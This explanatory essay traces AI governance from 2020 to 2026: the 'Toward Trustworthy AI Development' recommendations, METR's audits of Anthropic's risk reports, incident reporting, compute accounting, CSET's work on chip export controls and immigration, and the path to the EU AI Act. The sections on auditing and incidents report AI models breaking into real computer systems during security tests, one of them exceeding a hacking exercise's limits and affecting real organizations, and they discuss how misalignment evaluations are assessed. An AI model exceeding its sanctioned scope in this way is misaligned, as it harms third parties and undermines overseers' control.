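| Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of their design and operation | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability | Nobody can see why a model produces its answers | Developers and funders should support research that helps auditors |
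| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Few developers have the skills, and common standards are missing | Developers should share and use tools that they measure against common standards |
| **Hardware** | | |
| Secure hardware | Specialized AI chips lack the protections available on ordinary ones | Industry and academia should develop them, or agree on best practices |
| Compute measurement | Developers have no standard way to report the computing power they use | At least one lab should measure a single project in great detail |
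| Computing power for academics | Universities can't afford to test the largest systems | Governments should pay for more of it |

Several of these ideas came from computer security, where companies had already paid many millions of dollars to outsiders who found bugs. Bounties are harder to apply to AI because a biased model may have no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty could still be worth paying, since users benefit from knowing about the flaw. They also warned that interpretability could produce explanations that satisfy users without reflecting how the model works. Researchers struggle to catch this because they don't know how the model works either.

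Secure hardware relies on enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that protect data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the computer. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cites an experiment in which training a small image-recognition model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Those losses are small, but the experiment used an ordinary processor, and each new design of AI chip might need its own protections. Nvidia has since built such protections into its AI chips, starting with the H100, which it announced in 2022.

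Brundage and colleagues didn't think these proposals would be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Consumers and politicians might never ask for the evidence, and people harmed by a system might lack the power to change anything, even with proof that a developer's claim was false. So they concluded, as did the Partnership on AI, that regulation would be necessary.

But regulation is almost absent from the recommendations. Only the tenth is addressed specifically to governments, and it calls for funding. One would expect roughly this list from a project with an OpenAI employee as its first author, even if everyone involved was sincere. In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the lead author Haydn Belfield said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but had not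 known what concrete steps they could take. That seems generous, since a company may know what it could disclose and prefer not to.

### Auditing

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as users' personal data and models that criminals could misuse, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse. An outside auditor can examine the material privately and tell the public whether the company's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues described four ways to organize audits. An independent body could audit companies, backed by the government's power to punish them. Alternatively, the government could do the audits itself, private experts could do them, or companies could audit themselves and publish some of the results.

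Brundage and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles to auditing AI. There were no established methods, somebody would have to pay, and the field might be too varied for a single auditor's licence. Auditors would also need someone to hold them accountable. Brundage and colleagues found some reassurance in financial accounting, where companies prefer auditors with good reputations, but Arthur Andersen had an excellent reputation when it was approving Enron's accounts. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, two of the paper's authors, had proposed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets a goal, such as a certain level of safety, and private organizations compete to design oversight that achieves it.

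By 2026 private experts were doing some of this work. The best known are at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was one of the OpenAI authors in 2020. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

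Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks a lot like the structured argument that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. It sets out numbered claims, with supporting claims underneath. Claim 3, for example, is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims their developers did not intend) that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with four further claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

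In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because the models' limited capabilities won't keep the risk low for long.

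Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic was already offering better terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

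For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The public had to take the auditors' most important evidence on trust, even though the auditors themselves now saw more.

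Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trust is the wrong thing to ask for. In Cotra's view, AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should start by producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible for other scientists to judge. Such imprecision is a serious problem for the 2020 approach, which needs claims more precise than "very unlikely". Brundage and colleagues called vagueness perhaps the most critical obstacle to verification, but none of their ten recommendations asks developers to make their claims more exact.

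Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Clark, Barnes's fellow author in 2020, co-founded Anthropic.

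Gyges is right about authority. The evidence on independence is more mixed, because METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic also promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and, in January 2026, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits of the leading companies.

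### Sharing incidents

Brundage and colleagues defined an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. Companies mostly report good news, because everyone can learn from a published incident but only the company that publishes it gets the bad press. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party could collect incident reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the companies' names, while researchers looked for patterns in the reports. The Partnership on AI had already started a database, but volunteers and contractors were filling it from public sources.

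Another obstacle was antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. American courts have refused to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition made engineering work unsafe. Companies that want to share information therefore need clear rules about what they may disclose.

Even a company that regularly reports incidents may leave some out by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such case. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and in July disclosed three cases in which the models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It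 then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside review made the reporting more complete, and Anthropic could search again only because it had kept the logs.

Sometimes a tester reports a problem before the developer does. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

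Some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish anonymized annual summaries, much as Brundage and colleagues proposed. But the law defines incidents much more narrowly than they did. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic danger, so a developer might not have to report that its model broke into a company's network. The EU's AI Act also requires some reporting.

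State rules may not last. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

### Measuring computing power

Computing power, or compute, is useful to an auditor because it is hard to hide. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and accounts for only 4,000 of them in the project under review. The auditor can ask what the other 6,000 were used for. Brundage and colleagues thought compute might also be useful in arms control, since inspectors can count and track chips but not code, which is easy to copy.

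Measuring a project's compute is difficult. Researchers often count arithmetic operations, but an operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and a single project may use both. It may also run on several kinds of chip. If it starts from a model that someone else trained, it isn't obvious whose total should include the earlier training. The accounting also costs money, and only experts may be able to understand the result.

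For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues wanted a pilot and opposed a general requirement for comprehensive reporting. They were somewhat hopeful about a common standard because a few huge data centres were doing a growing share of the world's computing, so a small number of operators could adopt it for much of the industry.

Brundage and colleagues were also unsure who should see the compute figures. In 2020 AI researchers often published how much compute their results took. Brundage and colleagues approved, but they expected commercial secrecy to limit the practice and suggested that auditors might see the figures instead. By October 2026 Anthropic was citing compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and was offering its evaluators deep access in place of public disclosure.

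## How did AI governance research reach governments in 2020?

Unlike the 59 authors, CSET, a research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, wrote mainly for officials from the start. It launched publicly in February 2019 with a $55 million founding grant from Open Philanthropy, nearly three times what the foundation gave all of FHI in 2017 and 2018. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies.

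CSET's funding paid for data that a university researcher or a busy official would struggle to assemble. By late 2021, CSET held about 240 million scholarly documents and more than 55 million patents, and had spent over 40,000 hours cleaning and labelling data. It had also translated 357 Chinese and Russian documents into English, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and a series of articles on 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China couldn't make itself. Melissa Flagg, a former Pentagon research official who became a fellow at CSET, said she had more data and analytic ability there than she'd had inside the Pentagon.

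CSET's analysts turned this material into plainly written papers and briefed officials in person. They gave their 200th briefing in May 2020, an average of about three a week since the launch, and published their 50th analysis that September. Officials were evidently willing to listen, but these counts don't measure what they did afterwards.

### Chips

According to CSET, there was very little research in 2019 on computer chips and national security. Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, helped fill the gap. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) explained the American export controls in force in October 2020. Exporters needed a licence to sell some technologies to anyone in China, and officials usually granted it. Stricter rules applied to particular buyers and to military uses, and officials usually refused those licences. The main blacklist, the Entity List, included about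 180 Chinese organizations.

The general controls did not cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train most AI systems. Khan found it unclear whether the controls covered chips customized for AI.

One gap came from a formula. Exporters needed a licence for any photolithography scanner, a machine that prints circuits onto silicon, that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. The regulators defined the smallest printable feature as

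0.35 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best scanners of the older type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 50 nanometres. They escaped the rule, even though manufacturers used them for chips as advanced as the 7-nanometre generation.

American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. In 2018 companies applied for only seven licences for such equipment, apparently because the rules no longer covered much that American firms sold, and officials approved all seven. Khan noted that Chinese firms may also have been stockpiling in case of a future ban.

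Khan describes two export controls that had opposite results. In 2018 the US government barred exports to Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that had allegedly stolen trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant, but staff from its American equipment suppliers left, engineers from the Dutch supplier ASML soon followed, and the company halted operations in 2019. A 2015 ban on selling Intel processors to China's supercomputing centres "backfired", in Khan's word. The centres used a Chinese design instead, and their machine was the world's most powerful from 2016 to 2018.

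China could replace a chip but not the tools for making one. Two cases are limited evidence for a policy, but they fit CSET's broader conclusion that China still depended on the United States and its allies for manufacturing equipment, and that export controls would work only if countries like the Netherlands and Japan joined in.

### People

CSET's other early priority was immigration. CSET found that more than 90% of international students who completed AI-related PhDs in the United States were still in the country the year after graduating, and more than 80% were still there five years later. Its analysts argued for easier immigration, and in 2020 they told the Department of Homeland Security that a new student visa rule would probably do national security more harm than good.

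The figures are good evidence against the fear that foreign students mostly take their skills home. They are weaker evidence for changing immigration rules, since a high stay rate might mean the existing rules were working, and the figures leave out people who never came. Another CSET paper, "Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent", found that some American policies might be making it harder to attract and keep AI researchers.

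Tighter export controls on chip technology could easily drive away the engineers CSET wanted the US government to keep, because the controls also apply to foreign employees. An American employer needs a licence before a Chinese national without a green card can see controlled technical data, even in an office in California. Chinese nationals received 60% of these licences in the five years before 2018 but only 35% in 2018, and by 2019 some approvals took six to eight months. Khan reports that the delays disrupted hundreds of jobs at companies including Intel and Qualcomm.

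### Did officials act on the research?

CSET says that its chip findings were incorporated into the CHIPS for America Act, a law to support domestic chipmaking that Congress passed in its annual defence bill for 2021. It also says they contributed to the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, an official panel that advised Congress and the president.

The dates give little support to the first claim. Senators introduced the CHIPS bill in June 2020, four months before Khan's brief, and the chip industry was lobbying hard for it. CSET had published earlier work on chips and made recommendations for the bill after requests from Congress, so it may well have influenced some details. But CSET names no provision that legislators would have written differently without its work.

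The second claim is easier to believe but also less impressive, because Matheny was one of the 15 commissioners. The commission's report cites CSET, as does a White House review of chip supply chains from June 2021. These citations show that the people drafting the documents found the research useful, which is more than most think tanks can show, but not that it changed a decision.

The best evidence of CSET's influence is circumstantial and came later. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful GPUs and of more chipmaking equipment, closing gaps that Khan had described. By late 2021 Khan was on loan to the National Security Council, which advises the president on such questions. Matheny had left for a White House post in February 2021, and 19 former CSET staff and students had gone into public service in all. Under Dafoe's field-building model, these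 people were a large part of what the grant produced.

A new round of funding in August 2021 brought CSET's total to more than $100 million through 2025, and CSET added a biotechnology programme. Helen Toner became its interim executive director in 2025. She had been a GovAI affiliate in 2020 and was later on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Sam Altman.

### Was it wise to focus on China?

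Much of CSET's early work was about competition with China, a slightly odd subject for a group whose main funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One defence is that Washington was going to restrict trade with China anyway. It had blacklisted Huawei in 2019, before CSET published its first paper, and trade restrictions do more damage for less benefit when officials don't know which machines matter. Knowing this might also help with arms control, and CSET's director listed treaty verification among the subjects he hoped to take up.

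The objection is that the research could help start the race that safety researchers feared. GovAI warned in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that competition for economic and military advantage favours "speed and innovation over safety and stability". Export bans also give China a reason to build its own industry, as the supercomputer case showed. The articles on stranglehold technologies suggest that Chinese writers had already noticed the danger of depending on imports. This tension existed within one small community. Carrick Flynn, for instance, worked at CSET, was a GovAI affiliate and co-wrote *The Windfall Clause*.

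CSET's papers are easier to defend than its general focus, since Khan's brief is mostly descriptive and CSET argued for openness in its immigration work. But a research group can't choose which parts of its advice a government will take. Congress passed the chip subsidies and the government tightened export controls, while the sweeping immigration reforms never happened.

### Two international forums

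GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, an essay on 2020, describes much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions that will shape later decisions. Such institutions are hard to design because they must constrain people now but leave them free to adjust as circumstances change and they learn more. GovAI thought several noteworthy institutions had emerged that year, and that researchers had an opportunity to inform their design. Clement-Jones was also hopeful in *AI Risk & Accountability*, describing 2020 as a year of real progress in understanding what AI regulation needed, despite the pandemic.

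Two forums that opened in 2020 could advise governments but not bind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. In February 2020 it opened OECD.AI, a public website that collected national AI strategies and policies and data on research, jobs and investment. The OECD also had a network of outside experts, ONE AI, which CSET joined.

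CSET worked in the network's group on classifying AI systems, which was developing a framework to help officials describe a system and decide whether it was risky enough to deserve more attention. CSET also designed a study to test whether people could use the framework and how it compared with alternatives. This work mattered because a law that treats risky systems differently will fail if two officials put the same system in different categories.

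Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China was not a founding member. The partnership's experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Fourth Quarter and 2020 Annual Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems* lists the launch among efforts to build a global consensus on regulation.

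The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI had heavily overlapping memberships, and the OECD hosted the Partnership's secretariat, so it was never obvious why both forums were needed. In 2024 the two combined their AI work under the Global Partnership's name.

### Europe's test for high-risk AI

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mattered more because the Commission could turn it into a proposal for binding law. The Commission published the paper on 19 February and took comments until 14 June.

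The European Commission wanted new mandatory rules mainly for "high-risk" AI, which it proposed to define by two conditions. The AI had to be used in a sector where significant risks "can be expected to occur", such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be one where significant risks were likely. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but not the second, since a scheduling error rarely endangers anyone. Systems for recruitment or other decisions affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in any sector, as would remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

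Developers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and compliance with most of these would be checked before the product went on sale. Developers of other AI systems could choose to follow similar rules and earn a quality label.

The Commission received more than 1,250 contributions from around the world. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission* that 90% of respondents to the questionnaire were concerned that AI could violate fundamental rights. According to Science Business, 42% wanted a new legal framework, 33% thought changes to existing law could be enough, and 3% considered current law sufficient. Among all respondents, 42.5% agreed that new requirements should be limited to high-risk AI, compared with 54.6% of those from business. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages describe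 only those who answered, not Europeans in general.

### GovAI's advice

GovAI's submission, by Stefan Torges, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, supported the general approach but found a serious flaw in the test. The Commission asked whether risks were likely, but the worst accidents are usually unlikely. A system that causes one death every year and a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people both cause one death a year on average, but only the first has a risk that anyone would "expect to occur". GovAI's own example was AI in a nuclear power plant. GovAI recommended defining risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity.

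Its second worry looks especially well founded in hindsight. The two-part test suited a product with one job in one sector, but a personal assistant or a cybersecurity tool might work in many sectors and so escape it. In a footnote, GovAI cited GPT-3, which OpenAI had described only weeks earlier, as a sign that AI was becoming more general. The Scottish Government, another respondent, also had doubts about the test. In its *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, officials praised the test as clear but thought its simplicity might cause problems with complex uses.

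GovAI also wanted regulators to consider how many people use a system, how often they use it, and whether it could harm the public as well as individuals. Social media recommendations, for instance, might damage democratic debate without clearly violating any one person's rights. GovAI advised care in assessing such harms, because some popular claims about YouTube radicalizing its viewers had not held up when examined more closely.

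Some of GovAI's advice concerned how systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices. Mandatory pauses in trading helped the market recover, but a similar chain reaction between weapons systems might be irreversible. GovAI therefore suggested testing interacting systems together, under conditions that imitate the environment they will work in. It also wanted companies to disclose conflicts of interest, such as when a virtual assistant recommends its maker's products over better ones.

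Finally, it called for independent checks on high-risk products before they went on sale and for a shared database of AI incidents. It took the database idea from the 59-author report and compared the database with the records European regulators keep on the side effects of medicines.

### What survived in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The Act kept the White Paper's basic idea of stricter rules for riskier uses, with checks before sale, but dropped its two-part test. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of the uses on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. The list also includes recruitment and remote biometric identification, which the White Paper had treated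 as exceptions to its test. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring, whereas the White Paper had no category for banned practices.

GovAI's recommendations had mixed fortunes.

| Issue | GovAI's advice in 2020 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Combine probability and severity | Uses this definition |
| General-purpose AI | Make clear how the rules apply | Has a separate chapter on general-purpose models |
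| Scale of use | Consider the number of users and how often they use a system | Lists the number of users among the criteria for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models |
| Checks before sale | Require independent assessment | Lets developers assess most of the listed uses themselves |
| Incidents | Consider a shared database | Makes developers report serious incidents to national authorities |
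| Conflicts of interest | Consider requiring disclosure | Has no such requirement |

The first three rows don't show that GovAI changed the Commission's policy. GovAI took its definition of risk from a 2015 Commission document, so the Commission already had it. On general-purpose AI, the Commission's 2021 proposal came ten months after GovAI's warning and had no chapter on the subject. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added one during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release. If GovAI's submission had persuaded the Commission, the proposal should have included such a chapter. GovAI deserves some credit for being right early, but there is no evidence that its warning led to the change.

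### Where the Act stands in late 2026

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU is applying the law in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. Most of the remaining rules followed in August 2026. A further ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

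The rules for high-risk systems, which were central to the White Paper, still don't apply. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2027, almost eight years after the White Paper, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

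*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dismissed the amendments as more cosmetic than real, because they gave Brussels more time without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk AI. People who think those demands are reasonable object instead that Europeans must wait longer for protection. The law now applies to the general-purpose models that the White Paper left out, but not yet to the hospital and hiring systems that the White Paper mainly addressed.
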